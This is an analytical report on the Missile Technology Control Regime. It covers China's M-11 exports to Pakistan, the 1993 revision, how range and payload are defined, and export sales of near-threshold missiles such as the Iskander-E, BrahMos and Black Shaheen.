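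China made a broader pledge on 21 November 2000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S* (2007) quotes China as having "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Kan explains that this meant missiles that meet the MTCR threshold. The words "in any way" covered factories and blueprints, which the 1994 undertaking had not clearly covered. China also promised to publish a list of controlled items and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, to apply special scrutiny even to goods not on it.

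In return, the Clinton administration waived the sanctions that its finding about complete M-11s would have triggered, along with others for Chinese help to Iran. It also agreed to resume considering applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. Washington still imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients of the transfers, according to the American statement, which the Acronym Institute published.

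Kan cites a newspaper report that a Chinese company sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the first months of 2001. On 1 September, less than a year after China's new promise, the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for supplying missile technology to Pakistan. The following February the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said in Beijing that China should stop exempting contracts signed before November 2000. Roy had raised the same problem ten years earlier.

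China published its export regulations and control list on 25 August 2002. It modelled the list on the MTCR's, but Kan notes that the regulations contain no strong presumption against exporting Category I missiles. Exporters must obtain permission, but officials are not committed to refusing it, so the regulations are looser than the promise Qian signed in 1994. An American intelligence report covering 2011 stated that Chinese suppliers, which it described as "primarily private", were still providing missile-related items to Pakistan.

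Deliberate evasion may not explain all of this. According to Chen, economic reform had encouraged the Chinese army to earn its own income, and the central government struggled to keep military trading firms out of the arms business. In late 1992 it set up a group to license major arms exports. Bowen likewise attributes the gap between China's words and deeds to a fragmented system in which arms exporters acted with relative impunity. Components could plausibly have left the country without senior officials knowing, but it is harder to believe that 34 ballistic missiles did, particularly in the months after the foreign minister had given the United States a written assurance.

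### The case for China

Chen, a researcher at George Washington University, published her defence of China between the second sanctions and the joint statement. Wolfsthal answered her in the same journal that autumn.

Chen notes that seven Western-aligned governments wrote the rules without consulting China, which regarded the M-9 and M-11 as tactical rather than strategic weapons. She argues that if China had taken part, the negotiators could have resolved these questions of definition in the 1980s. Wolfsthal replies that several states that did not help write the rules now follow them without difficulty. He thinks China's participation would hardly have changed the threat on which the seven governments based their figures. He adds that if it would have produced weaker limits, China's absence was fortunate.

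His reply is more convincing about the numbers than about how to interpret them. Because "range" and "payload" were still undefined, an outsider asked to follow the rules had only the published wording to go on. But that wording included the word "capable" and set a payload figure as well as a range figure. Chen compares the M-11's range with the 300-kilometre limit but never discusses how a lighter warhead would affect that range. She therefore does not defend the reading that China's official position depended on.

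Her argument about enforcement is stronger. She writes that the MTCR is a set of guidelines and that it is naive to expect governments to treat it as a treaty. Yet the United States had made itself "judge, jury, and policeman", and other members had not followed it in imposing sanctions. Wolfsthal uses the first point against her, arguing that a government that sees the rules as non-binding might well have broken them even as a founding member. He does not address the unequal treatment in the American law. Bowen explains that the president could not impose sanctions for a sale that another member government had authorised, unless fraud was involved. A member could therefore license an export without exposing its companies to the penalties that Chinese companies faced.

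Membership would have removed much of this inequality. Chen wanted China to help shape the regime from within, but Wolfsthal thought China should first meet the existing standards. China applied in 2004. Admission requires consensus, and *Chinese Missile Technology Control*, a paper from the Danish research institute DIIS, reports that the United States still opposed the application two years later because China enforced its regulations irregularly.

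China could also reasonably object to being held to rules that changed after it had agreed to them, but this objection has no bearing on the M-11 because the Category I threshold stayed the same. China gave its written pledge in February 1992. In January 1993 the members extended their guidelines to missiles intended for chemical and biological weapons, a change on which China had no vote. The State Department was still seeking China's acceptance of the "current" guidelines in October 1994, and Kan considers it unclear whether China ever adhered to the revised version.

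China's strongest grievance was that the regime did not cover manned aircraft, which had little to do with the M-11's range. "Limiting missile exports without limiting fighter plane exports is clearly a double standard," a Chinese vice foreign minister said in November 1995, as Bowen records. According to Wolfsthal, China had lived within range of other countries' missiles for years, so it worried little about a few more countries owning them. But its air force consisted mostly of ageing copies of Soviet designs, and the F-16s would give Taiwan a large advantage. The United States had also promised in 1982 that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity.

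Wolfsthal largely agrees with the Chinese on this. He also calls American policy a double standard and accepts that the F-16 sale went against the 1982 commitment. He proposes a bargain in which Washington would restrict sales of advanced aircraft to the region and Beijing would unambiguously acknowledge that the MTCR covers the M-11.

He also suggests that China may have sent M-11s to Pakistan to make Washington cancel the F-16s. The dates make it doubtful that this was the whole reason. Bush had imposed sanctions over M-11 technology for Pakistan 15 months before he approved the F-16 sale, and Kan thinks China had probably planned the November 1992 delivery before that approval. The sale may have affected the delivery's timing, or made Chinese leaders less willing to stop it. China's grievance about American arms sales to Taiwan lasted much longer than the argument about 280 kilometres.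 In February 2002, Kan reports, a Chinese foreign ministry official told the Associated Press that these sales were "also a kind of proliferation".

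## What did the 1993 revision change?

While the United States and China were arguing about the M-11, the MTCR's members adopted new guidelines on 7 January 1993 and put a longer annex into effect on 1 July. The Category I threshold stayed at a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. The members widened the regime's purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction, and agreed to presume against exporting any missile that they judged a buyer would use to deliver such weapons. They also added Item 19, a Category II entry for missiles that can fly 300 kilometres but cannot carry 500 kilograms that far.

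### Warheads with no minimum weight

A nuclear weapon needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium, enough to sustain a chain reaction, so a crude one must be heavy. According to *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a handbook chapter on Item 19, the members listed lighter missiles because chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight. Richard Boucher, the State Department's spokesman, gave the same reason when he announced the new guidelines. Dybvik's *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles* (1993) reports that he called such weapons "small and light" and said that virtually every rocket or unmanned aircraft could carry some weapon of mass destruction.

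If Boucher was right, no payload limit could separate missiles able to carry chemical weapons from the rest. A limit close to zero would have covered much of the ordinary trade in missiles and drones. The handbook chapter lists 23 countries, including most of the regime's founders, whose companies produced Item 19-type systems.

Boucher said that the Gulf War of early 1991 had made the need for wider guidelines clear. Iraq had fired its modified Scuds at American forces and their allies, and inspectors later found that it had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). The Al-Hussein showed the weakness of the old list particularly well, because a seller could have described it as carrying only 300 kilograms.

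Some governments had been worried before the war. When Australia joined in July 1990, its ministers said they wanted to help control missiles "regardless of the type of warhead carried", according to Ozga. In December 1990 President Bush introduced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required American exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods if they knew the goods might go to a missile project of concern. Bowen writes that the Commerce Department at first opposed the measure because foreign competitors would not face the same controls. After the war, the administration pressed the other members to adopt similar rules.

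### From Tokyo to the new annex

The members met in Tokyo in March 1991, three weeks after the fighting ended. Canada suggested amending the annex to reflect the different distances and payloads involved in delivering chemical and biological weapons. The members agreed to revise it before the end of the year.

They did so at a meeting hosted by the U.S. Government in Washington that November, but rejected lowering the range thresholds. According to Ozga, they also approved Item 19 without putting it into effect. The meeting's statement described a wider scope only as desirable and promised interim steps and further study. Some members reportedly thought the existing guidelines were already too restrictive.

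The revised annex of November 1991 also explained the term "capable of", on which the Category I threshold depends. In the July 1994 version, the term describes equipment that is suitable for a purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified it accordingly. Although the explanation refers to equipment, parts, components and software and does not mention complete missiles, it supports the American view of the M-11.

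In April 1992 technical experts met in Rome and drew up criteria for judging whether a buyer wanted an import for peaceful uses or for a weapons programme. Ozga calls this the "intent test". The main decision came at the Oslo plenary that summer. According to the MTCR's *6th Plenary Meeting, Oslo, Norway, 29 June* (1992), the members agreed to extend the guidelines to missiles capable of delivering biological and chemical weapons.

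The United States wanted to go further in Oslo and control exports of any item to countries with suspicious missile projects. The other members reportedly supported the proposal but did not put it in the guidelines. The new presumption therefore covers complete missiles and anything on the annex, but not unlisted parts.

Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that officials had settled the technical details between the Oslo decision and the formal adoption on 7 January 1993 (Hansard 1993). All the members had put the decision into practice by that date, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Missile Technology Control Regime Concludes Canberra Meeting* (1993). Ozga notes, however, that the annex did not change in January. For almost six months the members had new guidelines, but the annex had no entry for a complete missile below the threshold.

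In March 1993 the members met in Canberra and approved Item 20, which covers rocket stages and engines for the missiles in Item 19. Ozga reports that they also set 1 July as the implementation date. In Odessey's *23 Countries Move Further to Control Missile Exports* (1993), however, an American official describes the difficult work on the annex as only beginning and expects agreement by the end of the year. Ozga's date is more reliable, because *International Legal Materials* printed an annex dated 1 July 1993 from a text that the U.S. Government supplied. Odessey also writes that the additions would cover missiles with ranges of "up to 300 kilometers", whereas Item 19 covers ranges of 300 kilometres and above. This was probably a slip, since the members had already refused to lower the range thresholds.

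Item 19 was the first entry for complete missiles outside Category I. *Arms Control* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 18 types of controlled item under the original rules. The 16 types in Category II included no complete missiles.

### The guidelines compared

The members kept most of the 1987 text. The main differences between the U.S. Government's guidelines of 1987 and its guidelines of 1993 are as follows, together with the later change to the annex:

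| Subject | From April 1987 | From January 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To limit the risks of nuclear proliferation | To limit the risks of nuclear, chemical and biological proliferation |
| Category I exports | Strong presumption of refusal | The same, "regardless of their purpose" |
| Missiles that a government judges to be for weapons of mass destruction | No separate rule | Strong presumption of refusal, whether or not the annex lists the missile |
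| Other complete missiles that reach 300 kilometres | Not listed | Listed from July 1993 as Item 19, with case-by-case review |

Under the U.S. Government's 1993 text, the new presumption applies if the exporting government judges, on "all available, persuasive information", that a missile or annex item is intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. In making that judgement, the government considers the factors used in a case-by-case review, among others. Boucher described a lower standard when he said that refusal would follow if shared information indicated that a missile "might be intended" for such a weapon.

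Bowen observes that the regime's focus became the "intention" of recipients, regardless of a missile's range and payload. This describes the rule for smaller missiles well, but it doesn't fit Category I, where the members added the words "regardless of their purpose". A buyer of Category I missiles therefore faces a presumption of refusal even if its plans are peaceful.

A dispute over space rockets may explain the addition. In spring 1992 Russia and India defended a sale of rocket engines by saying India would use them only for its civilian space programme. On 11 May, seven weeks before the Oslo meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian space organisations involved. The members gave no reason for the new words in their published statements, but the words counter the argument Russia and India had made.

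Each government judges a buyer's intentions for itself, so two members can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer. James LeMunyon, a former Commerce Department official, told Odessey that the US government wanted to know whether other members would treat an export application the same way. He called better coordination the regime's biggest challenge. Members can share intelligence, but a government that wants to make a sale may still not be persuaded by evidence of a weapons programme.

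### Three missiles under the old and new rules

The members only partly closed the payload loophole in 1993, although Boucher said that the new presumption applied to missiles "regardless of their payload or range". Three invented missiles show why. The middle columns assume that officials accept the seller's figures and have no evidence that the buyer wants weapons of mass destruction. The last column gives each missile's category based on its inherent capability, using the Scud-B as a rough guide to how range changes with payload.

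| Declared configuration | Entry under the 1987 list | Entry from July 1993 | Entry by inherent capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 km with 800 kg | None | None | Category I, because it could carry 500 kg about 370 km |
| 500 km with 450 kg | None | Item 19, Category II | Category I, because it could carry 500 kg about 480 km |
| 250 km with 200 kg | None | None | Item 19, if a lighter payload takes it to 300 km |

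The first missile resembles the M-11. Its declared range is too short for either Category I or Item 19, so the new entry makes no difference if officials accept that figure. They have a reason to reject it, because Item 19 refers to a missile's "maximum range" and a ballistic missile flies farthest with a light payload. But officials willing to recalculate the range with a lighter payload would also put the missile in Category I, as the American government did with the M-11.

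Item 19 made the most difference to the second missile. Its exporter now needed a licence, and the members' promise to consult one another after a refusal now applied to it. The exporter's government might also require the buyer's government to promise not to modify or copy the missile without consent. But as GAO's *Export Controls* explains, the presumption of refusal applies to Category II items only if a government judges that they are destined for weapons of mass destruction.

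For a missile like the Scud-B, adding 50 kilograms of payload reduces the range by only about 20 kilometres. The second missile could therefore carry 500 kilograms far beyond the range threshold, but the seller could still seek the milder treatment by declaring a payload of 450 kilograms. The Al-Hussein, with its declared payload of perhaps 300 kilograms, would have fallen into Item 19 in the same way.

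The engine might still put the seller's missile in Category I. Under both versions of the guidelines, a system that contains a Category I item is also in Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. The U.S. Government's copy of the July 1994 annex places rocket engines in Category I if they are usable in a missile above the threshold and have a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. The Scud-B's propellant load and engine efficiency imply a total impulse of about 8.5 million newton-seconds. A missile of similar power could therefore belong in Category I whatever its declared payload. The seller could argue that the exception for inseparable parts applies, especially to a solid-fuel missile, whose motor forms much of its body.

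Item 20 covers less powerful engines, down to 841,000 newton-seconds, if they are usable in Item 19 missiles but not in those above the threshold. It also lists factories specially designed to make these engines and stages. These factories belong to Category II, so the absolute ban on exporting Category I factories does not apply to them.

The third missile cannot meet the Category I threshold with any payload, but it might fall under Item 19, which has no minimum payload. If its range changed in the same proportion as the Scud-B's, cutting the payload by about a fifth, to 160 kilograms, would increase its range to 300 kilometres. If officials used only the declared figures, they could apply only the new presumption, and they would need persuasive evidence that the buyer wanted the missile for a weapon of mass destruction.

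For all three missiles, such evidence would have mattered much more than Item 19. A government that believed Pakistan wanted the M-11 for nuclear warheads would have had to presume refusal even if it accepted that the missile's range was 280 kilometres. The argument about the M-11's range therefore mattered less for any supplier that followed the new guidelines, though China had not clearly accepted them. For a buyer with no known weapons programme, the declared payload could still decide whether a sale faced a presumption of refusal or an ordinary review.

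### When did the trade-off clause appear?

Under the annex, a government reviewing an application to export a complete system in Item 1 or Item 19, or equipment for potential use in one, also "will take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". The same wording appears in the annexes of 1 July 1994 and June 1996. The introduction to the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still has a separate paragraph on this trade-off.

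The date the clause first appeared is uncertain. The 1987 summary of the annex does not include it, but the summary carries a warning that only the full text is authoritative. The clause refers to Item 19, which took effect on 1 July 1993, so the clause cannot have been in force in its known form before then. The members may have added it that day, or after their meeting in Interlaken, Switzerland, at the end of 1993, when they "introduced clarification of some listed export items", as Hogg told Parliament (Hansard (1994)). There may also have been an earlier version that mentioned only Item 1. The full annexes of 1987 and July 1993, in volumes 26 and 32 of *International Legal Materials*, would narrow the possibilities.

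The date affects how strong the American case against the M-11 was at different times. If the clause was new in 1993 or 1994, the United States could not cite it when Bush announced the first sanctions in May 1991, and had to rely on the word "capable" and on the physics. By October 1994, when Christopher and Qian signed their statement about "inherently capable" missiles, the clause had been in the annex for at least three months.

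The clause addresses the payload loophole more directly than Item 19 does. An official who follows it would ask how far the second missile could carry 500 kilograms, and would then have good reason to treat it as Category I. The handbook chapter supports this approach, noting that inherent capability "may differ significantly" from the manufacturer's specifications. But the clause only requires governments to take the trade-off between range and payload into account. It doesn't state that inherent capability determines the category, and it provides no method for calculating that capability. The members also didn't define "range" or "payload" until 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. Two governments could therefore follow the clause and still put the same missile in different categories.

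## Who decides what a missile is capable of, and how?

Each member government of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) decides for itself, but since 2002 the members have shared definitions of "range" and "payload". The newest edition of the MTCR's annex, dated 14 March 2024, still contains them, and the European Union continued to base its control list on that edition in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

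### Why the definitions came late

The June 1996 annex to the U.S. government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) defines "production", "technology" and "microcircuit", but not range or payload. The July 1994 edition doesn't define them either. The missile specialist Gormley (2002) told the U.S. Senate that the existing rules for range involved a straightforward calculation of a ballistic missile's longest trajectory. The 1996 annex contains no such rules, so they were probably informal.

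The guidelines worked badly for cruise missiles, whose manufacturers often gave the range for flight at low altitude. Gormley pointed out that such a missile can cruise at an efficient altitude and descend only when enemy radar becomes a danger. Speier told the Arms Control Association that some members had calculated ranges at inefficient altitudes and then argued that the guidelines allowed the exports.

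The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) connects the change to the sale of the Anglo-French Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates. The members discussed the problem after that sale but still had no consensus when Gormley testified in February 2002. He feared that Russia and China would use the confusion to sell similar missiles.

Seven months later, at their plenary in Warsaw, the members agreed on both definitions and on how to calculate the figures. Speier said that the new rule for cruise missiles "closed some very important loopholes". Each member then had to put the agreement into its own law, which took the United States almost a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) added the definitions to American export rules on 18 September 2003. The definition of range has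 hardly changed since then, but the members have widened the definition of payload for drones to include the removable structures that hold weapons and instruments.

### The test, step by step

An official starts with the words "capable of", which apply to an item if it is suitable for a use, even if no one has configured it for that use. In the annex's example, a memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a missile's guidance system, whatever the buyer wants it for. NASA's *MTCR Scope*, a briefing slide, summarizes the approach as "Capability regardless of name/kind".

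The members apply a narrower test to factories than to missiles. The annex controls production facilities that are "specially designed" for missiles, and a machine counts as specially designed for one type of component only if it cannot make other types. A seller may therefore benefit considerably from showing that a machine has other uses, which would not help with a missile.

Under the annex, range includes only the distance a missile or drone can travel in stable flight. Officials assume full tanks, a standard atmosphere and no wind. For a rocket, they use the trajectory that takes it farthest, so a deliberately short test flight doesn't lower its calculated range. For a cruise missile or drone, they use the most fuel-efficient speed and altitude and count a one-way trip, even if the drone normally returns. They disregard operational restrictions and the limits of telemetry and data links.

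The definition does not specify how much the missile carries on this flight. Suppose a missile can carry 700 kilograms for 220 kilometres and gains range with lighter payloads at the rate Ahn and Kwon found for the Scud-B. It would fly about 280 kilometres with 500 kilograms and about 310 with 400, so it could not carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Category I covers systems that can deliver 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres, and the natural reading is that a missile must meet both figures on the same flight. This missile would therefore belong in Item 19.

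What counts as payload depends on the type of missile. If a ballistic missile's re-entry vehicle separates from the body, officials count the whole vehicle, including its guidance equipment and decoys. If the warhead stays attached, as on the Scud-B, they count the munition and its fuzes, and add supporting structures and decoys only if these can be removed "without violating the structural integrity of the vehicle". The rule for cruise missiles is similar. The rule for attached warheads would not have fully settled the argument over the Al-Hussein's payload, which would still depend on how much of the casing formed part of the missile's body.

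Last, the trade-off clause would lead an official to estimate how far the missile could carry exactly 500 kilograms. The result may differ from the manufacturer's specifications, as *Other Rocket and UAV Systems* notes, and from the owner's intended use. The handbook chapter adds that an unmanned aircraft's capability can be harder to determine than a ballistic missile's.

Before 2002, a seller of the M-11 could have argued that the clause was irrelevant because a missile with a stated range of 280 kilometres fell under neither Item 1 nor Item 19. The definition of range makes this argument much harder to sustain, because the missile flies well over 300 kilometres with a light warhead.

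An official could calculate that a missile can carry 500 kilograms to 310 kilometres, approve it as an Item 19 system, and still claim to have followed the clause, because "take account of" does not prescribe a formula. The members also set no margin of error. A missile near the threshold could fall in either category if estimates of its range differed by 40 kilometres, as those for the Scud-B do.

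### Ways to lower the stated figures

A seller who wants a missile to fall below the threshold could change how it operates, or change the missile itself. The definitions deal with some of these measures better than others:

| Seller's measure | Relevant rule | Does the missile's official rating fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tanks only partly | Officials assume full tanks | No |
| Fit a data link that works only over a short distance | Officials disregard data links | No |
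| Limit the range in software | Officials disregard operational restrictions, but consider "design characteristics" | Probably not, if someone can easily lift the limit |
| Build a heavier casing | Officials count supporting structures as payload only if someone can safely remove them | Possibly, if the casing is part of the missile's body |

Without the rule on full tanks, the first measure would be very effective. Filling the Scud-B's tanks to 90 per cent would cut its range with the standard warhead from 300 kilometres to about 255, calculated by the method used earlier. The buyer could restore the lost range by adding propellant.

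The definition concerns how far a cruise missile can fly, regardless of whether it will hit a target. A short-range data link may make the missile less useful, especially if an operator has to guide it to a moving target, but the missile can keep flying after it loses contact.

Software limits are harder to classify. Suppose the manufacturer programs the flight computer to reject any target more than 290 kilometres away. This leaves the engine, the tanks and the wings or body unchanged, so there is a strong case for treating the limit as an operational restriction. But the annex describes such restrictions as "external factors", and the seller could answer that a limit inside the missile's own computer is part of its design. That answer is weak if a password removes the limit, but stronger if the buyer would have to write new guidance software.

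Under the annex, approval of an export also covers later software that corrects defects, but only if the software does not otherwise improve the item's capability or performance. A manufacturer's update that lifted the range limit would therefore need separate approval. The rule does not stop a buyer's own engineers from lifting the limit if they can change the software.

A manufacturer can exploit the definition of payload by making a missile's casing heavier. The Scud-B can carry 985 kilograms to 300 kilometres, so its manufacturer would have to add almost half a tonne of dead weight to the casing to bring the payload below 500 kilograms, and officials would probably notice. But for a missile that can carry 520 kilograms to 300 kilometres, 25 kilograms of extra structure would be enough, and the manufacturer could plausibly call it ordinary reinforcement.

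The seller might also claim that some of the weight in the nose keeps the missile stable, so it is "used to maintain flight" and is not payload, or that the missile becomes unstable with a lighter warhead, so the extra distance it flies doesn't count as range. Both claims could be true of a particular design. To check them, officials would need engineering data that perhaps only the manufacturer has.

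### Limits on components

A Category I component can put the whole missile in Category I, whatever payload the seller declares. Complete rocket stages are in Category I if they are usable in a missile above the threshold. For motors and engines usable in such a missile, the limit is still a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds.

The annex gives no reason for this figure, but the rocket equation suggests one. At the Scud-B's exhaust speed, producing 1.1 million newton-seconds takes about 490 kilograms of propellant. By the same method as before, a rocket with weightless tanks and no losses to gravity or air resistance could use that propellant to carry 500 kilograms almost exactly 300 kilometres.

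A real missile needs much more impulse. A scaled-down Scud-B that only just met the threshold would need about 4.3 million newton-seconds, so no realistic single-stage ballistic missile could meet the threshold with an engine below the limit. An engine somewhat above the limit can belong in Category I even if it comes from a missile that falls short of the threshold, provided it is usable in a more capable missile, perhaps as an upper stage.

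The propellant inside a solid-fuel motor determines its total impulse, but a liquid-fuelled engine can run for longer if engineers give it larger tanks. The current annex therefore judges a liquid-fuelled engine by the total impulse of the whole propulsion system it was designed or modified for. A seller would have to cut a Scud-B's propellant to about an eighth of the normal amount to bring it below the limit, and this would ruin the missile as a weapon.

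The limit on guidance sets is easier to avoid. A set belongs in Category I if it can keep a missile's error to 3.33 per cent of its range, or 10 kilometres at a range of 300 kilometres. The Scud-B is about ten times as accurate as this requires. But a government may treat a guidance set as Category II if it was designed for a missile with a range under 300 kilometres. The exporter must then state its end use and accept a limit on the quantity.

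Cruise missiles with jet engines have no equivalent of the rocket-engine limit. Gormley called the jet engine's capability the most critical variable in a cruise missile's range, yet the annex lists jet engines only in Category II. The members have widened that entry, though, lowering the thrust threshold in its general performance limits from 1,000 newtons in 1996 to 400 today. The entry also covers any jet engine designed or modified for an unmanned aircraft that can fly 300 kilometres, even if the aircraft cannot carry 500 kilograms.

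The members made a similar change for other components at their 2006 plenary. *Export administration regulations*, an American rule that implements the plenary's decisions, explains that certain controls now apply to items for any system able to fly 300 kilometres, "regardless of the payload capacity". Declaring a payload of 450 kilograms therefore doesn't exempt these items from licensing, although it may still keep the complete missile out of Category I.

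### Who applies the test?

The regime has no body that rules on a missile's category. The US government produces the annex handbook, MTCR (2017), which is not an official publication of the regime. The handbook advises officials to consider each product's technical specifications case by case. The members' technical experts meet to keep the annex up to date, but a government can classify a missile without their agreement.

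Hypersonic glide vehicles show how much discretion governments have in classifying missiles. A rocket carries the vehicle to a great height and speed, and the vehicle then glides and manoeuvres towards its target. *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Systems and Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Brockmann and Stefanovich, 2022) explains that governments can reasonably treat it either as the re-entry vehicle of a ballistic missile or as an unmanned aircraft. The annex defines neither "ballistic missile" nor "re-entry vehicle".

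Suppose a glider weighs 900 kilograms, including a 300-kilogram warhead. If officials treat it as a re-entry vehicle, the payload is 900 kilograms and the system belongs in Category I. If they treat it as a cruise missile, the payload is little more than 300 kilograms, and the complete system could fall into Item 19. The American handbook describes gliders as a potential type of manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle. Brockmann and Stefanovich think most of the technical arguments support this view, but they call the members' choice "both a technical and a political one". They proposed adding gliders to the annex by name, but the 2024 edition's entries for complete rockets and re-entry vehicles still do not mention them.

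Governments also have to decide how much modification turns a missile into a different one. The definition of range covers a missile with full tanks, but not clearly one with larger tanks. The annex does not specify whether an official should count the fuel a buyer could add by halving a cruise missile's warhead and using the empty space.

A very small change may be enough to bring a ballistic missile up to the 300-kilometre threshold. A scaled-down Scud-B that can carry 500 kilograms to 280 kilometres would need only about 90 kilograms of extra propellant, roughly 5 per cent more, to reach 300 kilometres. Iraq increased the Scud-B's propellant by more than a quarter when it lengthened the tanks to make the Al-Hussein.

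Such a missile might have counted as "inherently capable" under one of the two explanations of the term that American officials gave in 1994, but not under the other. Under the annex, an item can be "capable of" a use even if nobody has modified it for that use, but it is unclear whether this includes an item that would need modification to be suitable. One government can therefore approve the missile as it stands, while another refuses a similar one because of what it could do if a buyer slightly lengthened its tanks.

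## Do exporters still build missiles just below the line?

Russia, India, France and Britain have all offered foreign buyers missiles with a stated range of 280 or 290 kilometres, slightly below the MTCR's 300-kilometre range threshold. Russia has offered the Iskander-E, a ballistic missile with a maximum range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, according to *ISKANDER-E Tactical Ballistic Missile System*, a sales page from the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport. CSIS's *9K720 Iskander (SS-26)* gives the Russian army's version, the Iskander-M, a range of 400 to 500 kilometres.

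India and Russia jointly developed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile for use against ships and land targets. *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011), a post by the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis on Arms Control Wonk, reports that the two countries put its range at 290 kilometres. Gormley and Speier (2003), in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, give a range of 300 kilometres with a 200-kilogram payload.

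The Black Shaheen is a version of the cruise missile that Britain calls Storm Shadow and France calls SCALP-EG. The two countries sold it to the United Arab Emirates in the late 1990s. CSIS's *SCALP EG / Storm Shadow / SCALP Naval / Black Shaheen / APACHE AP* lists its range as 290 kilometres, compared with up to 550 for the original. Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* reports that American officials calculated a range of more than 400 kilometres for the export version.

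| Missile | Stated range | Stated payload | Higher range reported | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | 280 km | 480 kg | 400–500 km for the Iskander-M | Rosoboronexport; CSIS |
| BrahMos (early version) | 290 km | 200 kg | 300 km | Arms Control Wonk; Gormley and Speier |
| Black Shaheen | 290 km | Under 500 kg | Over 400 km; up to 550 km for Storm Shadow | CSIS; Times Aerospace |

On its seller's figures, the Iskander-E belongs in Item 19, and no exchange of payload for range can move it into Category I. Unlike China's M-11, it has a stated payload below 500 kilograms. With 500 kilograms, it would fly slightly less than its advertised 280 kilometres. If it traded payload for range at the rate Ahn and Kwon found for the Scud-B, its payload would have to fall to about 415 kilograms before it reached 300 kilometres.

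BrahMos has a small payload, so its maximum range determines whether it falls under Item 19 of the MTCR's annex. It does if officials accept Gormley and Speier's range figure, but if they accept 290 kilometres, the annex does not list the complete missile at all.

### The Black Shaheen sale

Storm Shadow descends from the Apache, a French missile for attacking runways. According to CSIS, the two have the same length, diameter and engine. The Apache weighs 1,230 kilograms, carries 560 kilograms of small bombs and flies 140 kilometres. Storm Shadow weighs 1,300 kilograms, has a 400-kilogram warhead and flies up to 550 kilometres. Storm Shadow's lighter warhead and higher launch weight leave it 230 kilograms more for fuel and other equipment, which helps explain why a version of the Apache worried export officials.

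In the mid-1990s the British company GEC-Marconi bid to supply the UAE with a long-range missile for its Mirage 2000 fighters. The trade magazine Flight International reported that the British government blocked GEC's first design, the PGM-4, because its range was close to 300 kilometres, and cleared it after the company shortened the range. Douglas Barrie, describing what seems to be the same bid under another name, reported a stricter objection from the Ministry of Defence, which thought a buyer could too easily increase the range. He also reported unease within the MTCR about the rival French bid, the Black Shaheen, because the modular design of the Apache, on which it was based, might allow it to exceed the threshold.

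The French bid won. Gormley dates the decision by French and British leaders to 1998. On 24 November 1998, the French group Lagardère announced that the UAE had signed a contract for missiles to arm 30 new Mirages. The supplier was Matra BAe Dynamics, which Lagardère owned jointly with British Aerospace. MEES's *UAE Purchases Missiles For New Mirage Fighters* (1998) cites press estimates of $1.78 billion to $2.09 billion for the whole contract, which also included other missiles. CSIS reports an order for 600 Black Shaheens but dates it to 1997.

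Britain had a smaller formal part in the export than its share in the company might suggest. In January 1999 a minister told Parliament that the government had licensed neither the missile nor its sub-assemblies. It expected to license sub-assemblies for export to France once the parties had agreed and put in place "suitable technical safeguards". Another minister said in December that this position had not changed. Hansard (1999) does not record what the safeguards were. They may have physically limited the missile's range or protected secret technology.

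The United States objected that the Black Shaheen belonged in Category I. According to Times Aerospace, France and Britain answered that its range was under 300 kilometres when calculated at sea level. American officials calculated the range at high altitude. Lewis, citing Gormley, writes that the missile cruises at high altitude. If so, the sellers had calculated its range for a flight path that its users would not normally choose.

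The sellers had also certified the payload at under 500 kilograms, but this would have helped them little if the American range figure was right. The Breguet range equation implies that adding 100 kilograms to a 1,300-kilogram missile with the same fuel reduces its range by about 8 per cent. A Black Shaheen that could carry 400 kilograms for 400 kilometres could carry 500 kilograms for about 370, if a heavier warhead fitted. The British government had accepted the general principle in March 1996, when a trade minister told Parliament that anyone assessing a missile must consider the trade-off between range and payload (Hansard (1996)).

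Lewis, in *More Saudi/Storm Shadow/MTCR*, writes that American intelligence and press reports suggest that the manufacturer, by then called MBDA, also reduced the Black Shaheen's fuel load. The same sources still placed the missile in Category I, though Lewis believed others disputed this. Under today's rules, the change would lower the missile's official range only if MBDA fitted a smaller tank. CSIS lists both versions at 1,300 kilograms, which is odd if the Black Shaheen carries much less fuel, but the listing may repeat the original's weight.

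France and Britain could have treated the sale as one of the rare Category I exports that the guidelines allow, as the United States had done when it supplied Tomahawk cruise missiles to Britain. But they would have had to concede that the missile was in Category I. Gormley sees drawbacks in either course, because open exceptions make it harder to object to other countries' sales and a disputed sale sets a precedent. The missile's stealthy design also gave it the qualities that had worried the MTCR's founders about ballistic missiles, such as giving little warning and being hard to defend against.

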